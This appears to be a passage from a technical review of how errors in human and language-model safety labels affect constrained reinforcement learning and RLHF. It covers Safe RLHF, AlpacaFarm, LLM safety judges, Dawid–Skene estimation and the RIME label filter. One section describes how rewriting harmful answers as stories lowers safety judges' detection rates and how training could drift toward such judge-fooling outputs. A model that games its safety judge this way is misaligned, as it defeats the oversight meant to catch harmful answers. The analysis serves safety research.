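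It gives each segment $\sigma$ a score $u(\sigma)$, which is high if the policy is more likely than a reference policy to behave as in that segment. With $y=1$ for a safe label and $y=-1$ for an unsafe one, the probability that the policy classifies the segment correctly is

$$p(\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y\,u(\sigma)}}.$$

A segment with a score of 2 gets a probability $p$ of 0.88 if its label is "safe" and 0.12 if its label is "unsafe". PreSa then searches for the policy that best fits the preferences while keeping the average of $p$ at or above a chosen level $\delta$. It enforces this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, as PPO-Lagrangian does.

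The constraint therefore requires agreement with the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose evaluators wrongly label 10% of a group of nearly identical segments. The policy's average agreement on that group can't exceed 0.9, whatever score it gives. If all segments were like this and $\delta$ were 0.95, no policy could satisfy the constraint. Because the collection is fixed, the evaluator also never sees what the new policy does. An overlooked hazard stays in the data as a "safe" example, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

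In the driving study with real people, Gong and colleagues report that PreSa completed the task better and behaved safely more often than methods that used only preferences. It also did better than Safe RLHF, a method from language-model training that first learns separate reward and cost functions. The conference paper includes neither scores nor the number of evaluators, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the advantage was.

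The same paper contains a stronger claim, that PreSa was at least as safe as methods with access to the true cost function, "despite relying only on human feedback". This refers to the benchmark tests, where a script derived the preferences from the true reward and the safety labels from true cost thresholds. The result is impressive for a method given only coarse labels, but it doesn't show whether PreSa would do as well with feedback from people. Comparing the scripted and human driving results can't show this either, because the scripted tests used the MetaDrive simulator and the human study used a different one.

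### Which gaps come from errors?

Of these studies, only the one by Ibarz and colleagues measured how often people made mistakes and then gave an oracle the same error rate. If the oracle's results become as bad as the human ones, mistakes are enough to explain the human results. Otherwise, there must be another cause, such as a different goal, delayed labels or mistakes that cluster in the wrong places. The table applies this reasoning to the main results.

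| Study and task | Result with people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: Ant, Enduro | Better than the script | Different goals: credit for standing upright or for nearly overtaking |
| Christiano and colleagues: Q\*bert | Much worse | Probably errors, because the clips were confusing |
| Christiano and colleagues: most other games | Similar or slightly worse | Unknown: mistakes, inconsistency or uneven pace |
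| Ibarz and colleagues: Breakout, Pong | Clearly worse | Mainly different goals, since random mistakes did little harm in most games |
| Ibarz and colleagues: Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | Both mistakes and different goals, in unknown proportions |
| Rahtz and colleagues: unsafe acts in training | No scripted version for comparison | Errors of steering |
| Low and colleagues: HalfCheetah | No scripted version for comparison | Unknown |

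The gaps with the clearest explanations come from different goals, and these can't be counted as human failures without further argument. Both Atari studies scored every agent by the true reward, so contractors who wanted something else lowered the result unless the difference happened to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors thought that the character shouldn't die, which is a sensible safety label even though it distorted feedback meant to reflect the game's score.

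The contractors' answers had to express both the goal and the danger, which was a problem because an agent that stays put never dies. A learned constraint might have worked better, because the agent could have pursued the game's own score while the contractors' objections to dying were used only to limit its behavior. Nobody seems to have run that experiment, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the contractors' labels and how much from turning them into a reward.

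## Can a language model stand in for human safety evaluators?

In the Atari studies, contractors had to express a goal and a danger in the same answer. With chatbots, researchers later collected the two judgments separately and handed much of the judging to language models. These models can apply a clear written rule about as consistently as people do, but they are much worse at reproducing human disagreement and tend to repeat a mistake on every item of the same kind.

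### One model for help and another for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, to be as helpful as possible without giving harmful answers. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fit a language model to people's preferences. In the constrained problem, the chatbot is the policy, the user's question is the state and the whole answer is the action.

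Crowdworkers labelled each answer "safe" or "unsafe", and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless. Separating the two judgements raised agreement between crowdworkers from 61.65% for a single overall preference to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, which means they still disagreed about safety in about a third of cases.

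A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. Let $C(y)$ be the learned cost of answer $y$. In each pair, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the cost model's loss is

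$$L_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The first part of the loss puts the two answers in the right order. The second pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Comparisons alone can rank answers but can't set a threshold for which ones are acceptable, so the second part sets it at zero. If a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one has a cost of −1, the loss is 0.49. If the network added 5 to both costs, the first part would stay the same, but the harmless answer would have a cost of 4, which is above zero, and the total loss would rise to 4.07.

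On test data, a cost model trained on all rounds of labels ranked 70.44% of pairs the same way as the crowdworkers and matched 85.83% of their safety labels.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y)\big]+d\le 0.$$

Here $d$ is a margin that the engineer chooses, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. Because costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset a harmful one. Nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 10 average −1.7, which satisfies the constraint if $d$ is 1.5. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. A stricter guarantee on the learned cost can't correct errors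 in the labels it was learned from. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also process images.

The researchers trained the chatbot in three rounds, and from the second round on they searched for questions that provoked harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original chatbot's answers to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The project's crowdworkers also supplied the training labels, so this shows that the chatbot learned their standard. People with a different standard might have judged more of its answers harmful.

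### What changes when a language model writes the labels

An engineer can use the same loss with labels from a language model. The prompt contains a definition of harm, the question and one or two answers, and a program stores the model's reply as the label. The cost function then estimates how one model responds to one prompt. The same standards and blind spots affect every label, whereas they would vary across a group of crowdworkers.

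Dai and colleagues didn't train on such labels, but they compared people with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as judges of the finished chatbots. They reported the results as Elo scores, which come from chess and turn wins and losses into points. Over the three rounds, harmlessness rose by 238 points according to people and 268 according to GPT-4, while helpfulness rose by 364 and 245. On the usual Elo scale, people would find the final chatbot more helpful than the original in 89% of comparisons, and GPT-4 would in 80%. The researchers call the two evaluations "almost consistent", which is fair for harmlessness but overstates the agreement on helpfulness. Even where the totals are similar, people and GPT-4 may disagree about many individual answers.

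If the same language model writes the labels and scores the result, the experiment is circular, just as it is when an oracle does both. The oracle's cost function is correct by definition, but a language model can wrongly approve a type of answer when labeling the training data and then approve it again in the final test.

### How AlpacaFarm imitated unreliable people

*AlpacaFarm* is the best-known early attempt to simulate human evaluators with language models, but it dealt with the quality of answers, not their safety. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap way to predict which training methods would work with human feedback. Their simulated annotators read an instruction and two answers, then chose the better answer.

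A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people about 65% of the time, close to the 66% rate for another person, but its labels were far too consistent. Individual labels differed from the majority of other labels for the same item 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for GPT-4.

They therefore built a pool of 13 annotators, five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older model called Davinci003. The annotators had different prompts and examples. One had instructions to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones. This raised the variability to 26%. For training, the researchers also flipped 25% of the pool's labels at random, which raised the variability to 43%, higher than that of human annotators. The program did this by replacing half of the labels with random ones, about half of which matched the originals.

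This noise was meant to reproduce over-optimisation. A learned reward is only an estimate, so a chatbot optimised too strongly for it eventually gets worse. One way to vary the strength of optimisation is to generate $n$ answers, keep the one with the highest learned reward, and change $n$. With human labels, the quality of the chosen answers first rose and then fell as $n$ increased. The simulated annotators reproduced this fall only when some of their labels were random.

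| Source of the training labels | Did quality eventually fall? |
|---|---|
| People | Yes |
| 13 annotators, with random flips | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt, with random flips | Apparently, but less strongly |
| 13 annotators, no flips | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no flips | No |

Varying the annotators was therefore not enough by itself. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced the effect. (One sentence in the paper gives the second rate as 0.17%, evidently a mistake.) Because they chose the rate this way, the result isn't independent evidence that a quarter of human labels are random. The same kind of evaluator also supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the tests couldn't reveal errors shared by both.

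The simulator ranked eleven models much as human feedback did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. Only four of those models had learned from comparisons. The others were ready-made or had been trained on example answers alone. The simulator put the four in the right order, which is encouraging, but four models are not much evidence for a general rule.

The most realistic annotators turned out to be poor teachers. People compared answers from four chatbots with answers from Davinci003:

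| Training | People preferred the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Starting point, no comparisons | 44% |
| Human labels | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 annotators with random flips | 43% |

Researchers who want to know how a method will cope with human feedback need the noise in the labels, but they should leave it out if they only want a better chatbot. Dubois and colleagues also found biases that the noise couldn't fix. The simulated annotators favoured answers from the model doing the judging, and they tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so the researchers randomised the order.

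### How well do recent safety judges agree with people?

Language models that rate another model's answers, called judges, do well when they have a specific rule to apply. For *EUDAIMONIA*, a judge and six people checked answers for one described violation. The judge agreed with a person in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71, close to the 0.76 between people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that, on 80 examples, two judges' severity ratings for final answers had an average correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings, higher than the 0.78 between people.

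*Chain of Risk* concludes that its judges are a reliable proxy for people, which may be right for its overall scores. But an agreement rate doesn't show which items a judge gets wrong. Suppose people each get one item in ten wrong, at random. A judge with the same error rate will agree with them as often as they agree with one another, whether its errors are scattered or all concern answers about self-harm. If they all concern self-harm, a constraint learned from the judge's labels could offer almost no protection against unsafe answers on that topic.

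Results for separate topics suggest that the judges' errors cluster. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), judges agreed with human raters on 62% to 71% of items overall, but every judge fell below 60% on self-harm. The best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral" but 0.34 on "Embellishes". Whether a reply refers someone to help is probably easier to judge than whether it embellishes a delusion.

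That study also tested the majority vote of a three-judge jury. The jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, no better than the best single judge's 0.75. One reason may be that judges apply different safety standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably self-consistent but often disagreed with one another, especially about cultural sensitivity.

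Judges can also be wrong in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges and three human raters decided whether 50 medical answers dealt appropriately with uncertainty. The human raters approved 52% (the stricter clinician), 54% and 70% of the answers, while the judges approved between 66% and 84%. If all the evaluators are lenient, their vote will be lenient too. If they labelled training data, the learned constraint would probably be too loose, as it was when TraCeS learned from a lenient script to accept twice the original cost limit.

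### When 60 of 100 people say "unsafe"

Most of these tests compare single labels or ratings, which is a poor way to check whether a model can stand in for a group. Suppose that 100 people judge an answer and 60 call it unsafe. A language model that labels it unsafe every time always matches the majority label and agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A second model answers "unsafe" in 60% of its runs and "safe" in the rest. It reproduces the group's split exactly, but it matches the majority only 60% of the time and a randomly chosen person $0.6^2+0.4^2$, or 52%, of the time. A test that counts matches would score the first model higher, although its labels don't show that 40 people disagreed.

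The difference affects the learned cost. If a share $p$ of an answer's labels are "unsafe", the safety labels in Safe RLHF's loss pull the answer's cost towards $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.

| People who say "unsafe" | Cost from people's labels | Cost if a model always gives the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 2.9 | Rises without limit |
| 60 of 100 | 0.4 | Rises without limit |
| 40 of 100 | −0.4 | Falls without limit |
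| 5 of 100 | −2.9 | Falls without limit |

In practice, the network's limited training would keep the costs in the last column finite. But the model still labels a borderline answer the same way as one that almost everyone rejects. It also turns the small difference between 60 and 40 people into the largest possible one. An engineer couldn't use these labels to hold the chatbot to answers that at least 90% of people accept.

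The conversation about the lynching tree was close to this example. A model that always called the conversation unsafe would match the majority, but it would agree with Black evaluators about twice as often as with White ones, and its labels wouldn't show that the groups differed.

Even the second model would be a crude simulation of 100 people. Its answers vary randomly between runs, whereas many of the 40 dissenters would presumably repeat their answers and object to similar verdicts in other cases. When nearly everyone agrees, the majority label describes almost the whole group, so the distinction hardly matters.

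### Predicting the spread of answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well 45 language models could predict distributions of human answers. Their benchmark combines 20 data sets of multiple-choice questions, from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys. For most chatbots, a prompt describes a group of people and asks what percentage of them would choose each option. The basic score is

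$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ gives every option an equal share. TVD, the total variation distance, is the fraction of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a guess of equal shares scores 0.

On the item with 60 "unsafe" answers, equal shares are off by 0.10. A prediction of 55% is off by 0.05 and scores 50, while a prediction that everyone will say "unsafe" is off by 0.40 and scores −300. To avoid such extreme scores on nearly even questions, SimBench actually divides by the average distance for the whole data set. With a divisor of 0.335, the average for the benchmark's general-population questions, the unanimous prediction would score −19, which is still worse than guessing equal shares.

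The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. These models date from early 2025 or before. Larger ones generally did better, so today's would probably score higher, although extra reasoning time brought no clear benefit. One of the 20 data sets is DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations with dozens of safety ratings each. Prediction accuracy on DICES was near the middle of the 20 in a regression that adjusted for the model and for how divided people were.

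Part of the difficulty comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. It improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. On questions with two options, tuning went from helping to hurting at a split of about 76 to 24, so it would make predictions worse for an item with a 60–40 split. They suggest that instruction tuning rewards a model for settling on one best answer. A safety judge that does this will probably do well on clear cases but understate disagreement on the others.

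Predictions also got worse when the prompt specified a particular group, by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differed, so the decline is probably smaller on ordinary questions. These results come from five large social surveys, not from DICES, so they don't show how well a model can predict which groups will find a chatbot's answer unsafe.

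### Sensitivity to wording and style

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of a judge's prompt and found that wording alone changed the measured share of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points for a single judge. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a judge's scores under a paraphrased prompt correlated with its scores under the original, which seems to suggest that wording matters less.

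Both findings can be true, because a correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If a new wording adds 0.2 to every harm score, the old and new scores correlate perfectly, but every answer that scored between 0.3 and 0.5 now crosses a cutoff of 0.5. This wouldn't affect a method that only ranks answers, but a learned constraint needs the cutoff in the right place. People also change their ratings when a request is reworded, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, but they don't all change them in the same way.

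The style of the answer can matter as much as the prompt. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers as stories. People's judgments hardly changed, but the miss rates of three specialised safety judges rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. A fourth judge became slightly too strict. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made all four a little more accurate.

Nobody had designed the stories to fool the judges. Training a chatbot is more likely to produce answers that do, because it rewards the chatbot whenever a harmful but helpful answer gets a low cost. If stories lower the learned cost, training will favour stories, just as the invented driving agent learned to pass on the hard shoulder. The judge would then flag fewer and fewer violations.

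### Cheap labels and repeated errors

The practical case for using model labels is strong. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 for 1,000 human comparisons and $12 for the same number from their pool of model annotators, without random flips. At those prices, the 41 million answers in one full run of Chen and colleagues' algorithm would cost about $12 million from people and $500,000 from models. A model can also relabel the same data under a revised rule within hours, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment with the same fixed model and prompt.

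Using a model to label answers also spares people from reading harmful material all day. The crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF project judged answers in 14 categories of harm for an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, and the project held regular meetings to reduce their stress. Someone still has to check the model's labels, but reading a sample of a few hundred answers is much less of a burden than reading the whole data set.

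Against this stands the problem of errors that repeat. Suppose an evaluator's error on an item has a part $b$ that all evaluators share and an independent part with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of an average over $n$ evaluators is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If five people each miss 20% of hazards independently, their majority vote misses only about 6%. But a model that overlooks the same 20% every time will still miss them no matter how many times it is queried.

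People can share errors too. In DICES, a gap remained between the majority and the specialists even with a hundred evaluators per conversation, so repeated errors are not automatically a reason to prefer people. For a plain violation of a written rule, a model judge may well repeat fewer errors than tired crowdworkers share with one another. But when only some people in a group notice a hazard, their disagreement appears in the data, whereas a consistent judge that overlooks the hazard labels it "safe" every time.

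AlpacaFarm also relied on a labelling model much more capable than the model being trained. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the most advanced models have no more capable model to use. The evidence is even thinner for robots and cars, because a judge has to recognise danger in images or movements instead of text. Tetteh and Fleming's test of CLIP in a racing simulator was not encouraging.

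## Which remedies for unreliable labels work, and at what cost?

Engineers can undo much of the damage from random labelling errors, but no calculation on the labels can reveal a hazard that every evaluator missed. The remedies differ mainly in whether they need several people to label the same segment, known error rates, or a cost function that is already mostly right.

### Several votes on each segment

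If evaluators each err independently 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, a vote of five about 5.8%, and a vote of nine 2.0%. Each additional label therefore helps less than the one before.

People who watch for rare hazards probably raise few false alarms, so even one "unsafe" vote out of five can be strong evidence that a segment is unsafe. Majority vote is therefore not always the best rule for safety labels. The table compares three rules, assuming each evaluator raises a false alarm on 1% of safe segments.

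| "Unsafe" votes needed, out of five | Hazards missed if each evaluator misses 20% | Hazards missed if each evaluator misses 60% | Safe segments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 68% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 8% | 4.9% |

When a hazard is hard to see, a majority vote of five evaluators does worse than a single evaluator. Rejecting a segment if any one of the five votes "unsafe" catches most of these hazards, but if only 3% of segments are unsafe, most of the rejected segments will be safe.

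All these figures assume that people make errors independently. If five people overlook a cyclist because he is barely visible in the replay, none of the rules in the table can correct the mistake, and the engineer needs a better replay or somebody who knows what to look for.

Five labels per segment cost five times as much as one, but an engineer can stop as soon as three evaluators agree. With a 20% error rate, this takes 3.6 labels on average and always gives the same majority as collecting all five. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) saves labels by estimating which planned ones would probably disagree with the majority and cancelling them in advance. In tests on two image data sets that people had labelled through a professional platform, this removed over 35% of the repeated labels and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts. The saving is worthwhile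 if the majority is right, but for rare hazards the method may cancel the most valuable labels, those from the few evaluators who would have noticed the danger.

### Error rates without an answer key

A vote gives a careless evaluator as much weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the correct answers, using patient records as an example.

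It may seem impossible to grade people without an answer key, but their agreement with one another contains the necessary information. Suppose that evaluators A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. A and B will then agree on 74% of segments, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If $p_A$ is A's accuracy and $g_{AB}$ is the rate at which A and B agree, then $2g_{AB}-1=(2p_A-1)(2p_B-1)$, and the same holds for the other pairs. Someone who knows only the three agreement rates can therefore calculate

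$$(2p_A-1)^2=\frac{(2g_{AB}-1)(2g_{AC}-1)}{2g_{BC}-1}=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,$$

which gives $p_A=0.9$. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method also has to assume that evaluators are right more often than not.

The full Dawid–Skene model gives each evaluator $i$ a separate miss rate $m_i$ and false-alarm rate $f_i$. Let $u_{ij}$ be 1 if evaluator $i$ called segment $j$ unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi$ be the share of segments that are unsafe. The algorithm starts with a rough guess for $q_j$, the probability that segment $j$ is unsafe, such as the share of "unsafe" votes. It then grades the evaluators against that guess:

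$$m_i=\frac{\sum_j q_j(1-u_{ij})}{\sum_j q_j},\qquad f_i=\frac{\sum_j (1-q_j)\,u_{ij}}{\sum_j (1-q_j)}.$$

Next it sets $\pi$ to the average of the $q_j$ and uses the grades to improve the guess:

$$q_j=\frac{\pi A_j}{\pi A_j+(1-\pi)B_j},\quad A_j=\prod_i(1-m_i)^{u_{ij}}m_i^{1-u_{ij}},\quad B_j=\prod_i f_i^{u_{ij}}(1-f_i)^{1-u_{ij}}.$$

$A_j$ is the probability of the votes on the segment if it is unsafe, and $B_j$ is their probability if it is safe. The two steps alternate until the estimates converge. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation (EM).

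Suppose the algorithm estimates that 3% of segments are unsafe, that evaluator A misses 10% of unsafe segments while B and C each miss 60%, and that all three wrongly flag 0.5% of safe segments. If only A calls a segment unsafe, the formula gives a 67% probability that A is right, even though the majority labeled it safe. If only B calls it unsafe, the probability that B is right is 13%, because A would probably have noticed a real hazard.

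*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) proves that a version of the Dawid–Skene method can succeed where voting fails. In its example, a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. With 5 experts among 101 evaluators, the majority would be wrong about 30% of the time. As the crowd grows, voting becomes reliable only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the number of evaluators. The Dawid–Skene method can identify the experts, and its error rate falls exponentially with the number of experts.

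The same paper has a counterexample that matters more for safety. Suppose that half the evaluators are right about lane departures 80% of the time but guess about close passes, and the other half do the reverse. Because lane departures are common and close passes are rare, the method grades everyone mostly on lane departures and gives the people who understand close passes almost no weight. With 10,000 segments, 100 of them close passes, Gao and Zhou's lower bound gives at least a 30% chance of 12.5 or more wrong labels, though the theorem strictly applies only to large enough numbers. Majority voting does better here because it never discounts the people who understand close passes.

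*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes each evaluator behaves consistently and that evaluators' errors are independent given the true label. Shared blind spots violate the second assumption. The algorithm relies on agreement between evaluators, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". If four evaluators overlook close passes and the fifth reports them, the algorithm will probably label the passes safe, treat the fifth evaluator's reports as false alarms, and give less weight to that person's other warnings.

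The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations from *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012), its accuracy fell quickly as the number of items shrank. Rare hazards make this worse. If 30 of 1,000 segments are unsafe, the estimate of each person's miss rate depends on only those 30, even if that person labelled all 1,000.

A variant can estimate the errors of a single AI model. In *BayesPath* (2026), a model labelled several views of each tissue slide. Using these labels and a separate starting estimate for each slide, the algorithm recovered the model's main misreadings, such as heart tissue labelled as muscle, without seeing the correct answers. The method needs some outside information, such as these starting estimates, because otherwise it can't distinguish a model that always makes the same mistake from one that is always right.

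### Correcting for known error rates

If engineers know how often evaluators miss hazards and raise false alarms, they can build those rates into training. Let $\hat c$ be the network's estimated probability that a step is truly unsafe, and let $m$ and $f$ be the miss and false-alarm rates. The predicted probability of an "unsafe" label is then $f+(1-m-f)\hat c$. A noise-corrected loss compares the labels with this probability instead of with $\hat c$, which accounts for labeling errors. With enough data and the right rates, the network learns the true probability that a step is unsafe.

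Another version leaves the network's prediction alone and changes the loss for each label. If $\ell_u$ and $\ell_s$ are the ordinary losses for "unsafe" and "safe" labels, the corrected loss for an "unsafe" label is

$$\tilde\ell_u=\frac{(1-f)\,\ell_u-m\,\ell_s}{1-m-f},$$

and the formula for a "safe" label swaps the roles of $m$ and $f$. On average, the corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on correct ones. The price is a noisier training signal, because the formula divides by a number that approaches zero as the labels become less informative.

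Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. made a simple correction of the first kind by allowing for random answers. They included it in their main experiments, so those results don't show how much it helped.

A small mistake about the error rates can have a large effect on a soft cost. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, the limit on the true cost is 40, and evaluators miss 30% of unsafe steps and raise false alarms on 1% of safe ones. The engineer should set the limit on the measured cost at 37.6. An engineer who believes the false-alarm rate is 2% will set it at 47.2 and allow a true cost of almost 54.

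Measuring the rates that precisely takes many checked labels. If people wrongly label 1% of safe segments as unsafe, an estimate from 1,000 segments known to be safe would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Miss rates are harder to measure because unsafe segments are scarce. An engineer could add known hazards to the test, but people miss a smaller share of hazards when they are common, so the test would probably underestimate the miss rate.

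A single correction also fails if some hazards are harder to see than others. Suppose again that evaluators miss 60% of close passes behind a cyclist but only 15% of hazards overall. They then label close passes "unsafe" 40% of the time, and correcting for the average miss rate raises this to $0.40/0.85$, or 47%. That is still below 50%, so RLSF would give these passes no cost.

### Filtering out suspect labels

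*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need the error rates. It treats a label as suspect if the label strongly contradicts what the network has learned from the others. The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels.

RIME learns a reward function from comparisons between pairs of segments. For each comparison, it calculates the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the current reward function gives to the evaluator's choice. If the function gives every correct choice a probability of at least 90%, it gives every reversed choice a probability of at most 10%, so the loss for a reversed choice is at least 2.3. A cutoff below 2.3 would then catch all the reversed labels.

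In practice, nobody knows which choices are correct, so RIME takes $\rho$, the largest loss among the labels that it trusted in the previous update, and sets the cutoff at

$$\tau=-\ln\rho+\tfrac12\rho+\beta_t s.$$

Here $s$ measures how much the losses vary, and the weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the filter more tolerant early on, when the agent keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour. RIME sorts the labels again at each update, so a label that it leaves out once can return later. On the Walker task the cutoff settled at 0.972, which would produce these decisions:

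| Probability given to the evaluator's choice | Loss | What RIME does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | Trains on the label |
| 40% | 0.92 | Trains on the label |
| 5% | 3.0 | Leaves the label out |
| 0.05% | 7.6 | Reverses the label and trains on it |

A filter that starts with a random reward function would make random decisions. RIME therefore begins with a "warm start", in which the agent explores without labels and the reward network learns to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This doesn't teach the network the task, but it gives the filter a better starting point.

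Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with walking robots and robot arms, using a script that reversed 10% to 30% of the correct answers. They also added other remedies to PEBBLE, the algorithm RIME is built on. Adaptive denoising drops up to 30% of the labels, starting with those with the largest losses. Mean absolute error and t-CE are loss functions that limit the influence of any one label. Label smoothing trains on target probabilities of 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%. None of them uses known error rates. The table gives average results with 30% wrong labels, as returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the others.

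| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| With t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| With adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The two filters did best, although results varied so much between runs that RIME's small lead over adaptive denoising on Quadruped is not evidence that it works better. RIME also needed more labels as errors increased. With 30% wrong labels, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raised its success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%. More labels helped much less at higher error rates. On Walker with 45% wrong labels, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raised the return only from 164 to 313.

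RIME was also tested with five students who had no background in robotics. They compared clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot, knowing only that it should do backflips. Each student gave 100 answers per method without knowing which method had produced a clip. The labelling itself took about five minutes. RIME did much better than PEBBLE, and the robot trained with it learned to do several backflips in a row.

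Almost 40% of the students' answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. With that share of random errors, RIME failed on the Cheetah task even with 1,000 comparisons. RIME probably succeeded here partly because many of the students' "errors" weren't random. The students may have been comparing clips that were almost equally good, or they may have had a different idea of a good backflip. If so, 40% overstates how bad the labels were. However, Li and colleagues found in 2026 that errors that depend on the clips can be harder for RIME than random ones, though their tests used scripts and image-processing models, not people.

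Filtering is riskier for safety labels than for these comparisons, because "unsafe" labels are often rare, while neither answer to a comparison is. If 1% of labels are "unsafe", a network can begin by giving every segment a 1% chance of being unsafe. Every "unsafe" label then has a loss of 4.6, and every "safe" label a loss of 0.01. A filter with a cutoff of 0.972 would remove all the "unsafe" labels, right or wrong, leaving none to correct the network's predictions. Adaptive denoising could also remove them all, since it may drop many more labels than there are "unsafe" ones.

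Reversing suspect labels is even worse than deleting them. If an evaluator is the first to object to a manoeuvre that others have approved many times, the network may be confident enough to turn the warning into another approval. An engineer could avoid this by filtering only "safe" labels, or by sending suspect "unsafe" labels to another evaluator instead of deleting them. Both changes keep false alarms in the data for longer, but this mostly reduces reward, which is less serious than the accident a deleted warning can cause.

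### Choosing whose judgment counts

Voting, Dawid–Skene and filtering assume that each segment has one correct label. Where people hold different standards, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a network to predict how each individual would label a new item. The engineer then chooses a "jury" of these simulated evaluators to decide the label.

The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 raters also stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The network predicts how each person would rate a comment by combining what it has learned about the comment, the person and the person's groups. An engineer chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury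 and takes the median of those averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little influence.

On comments outside its training data, the network's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black evaluators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

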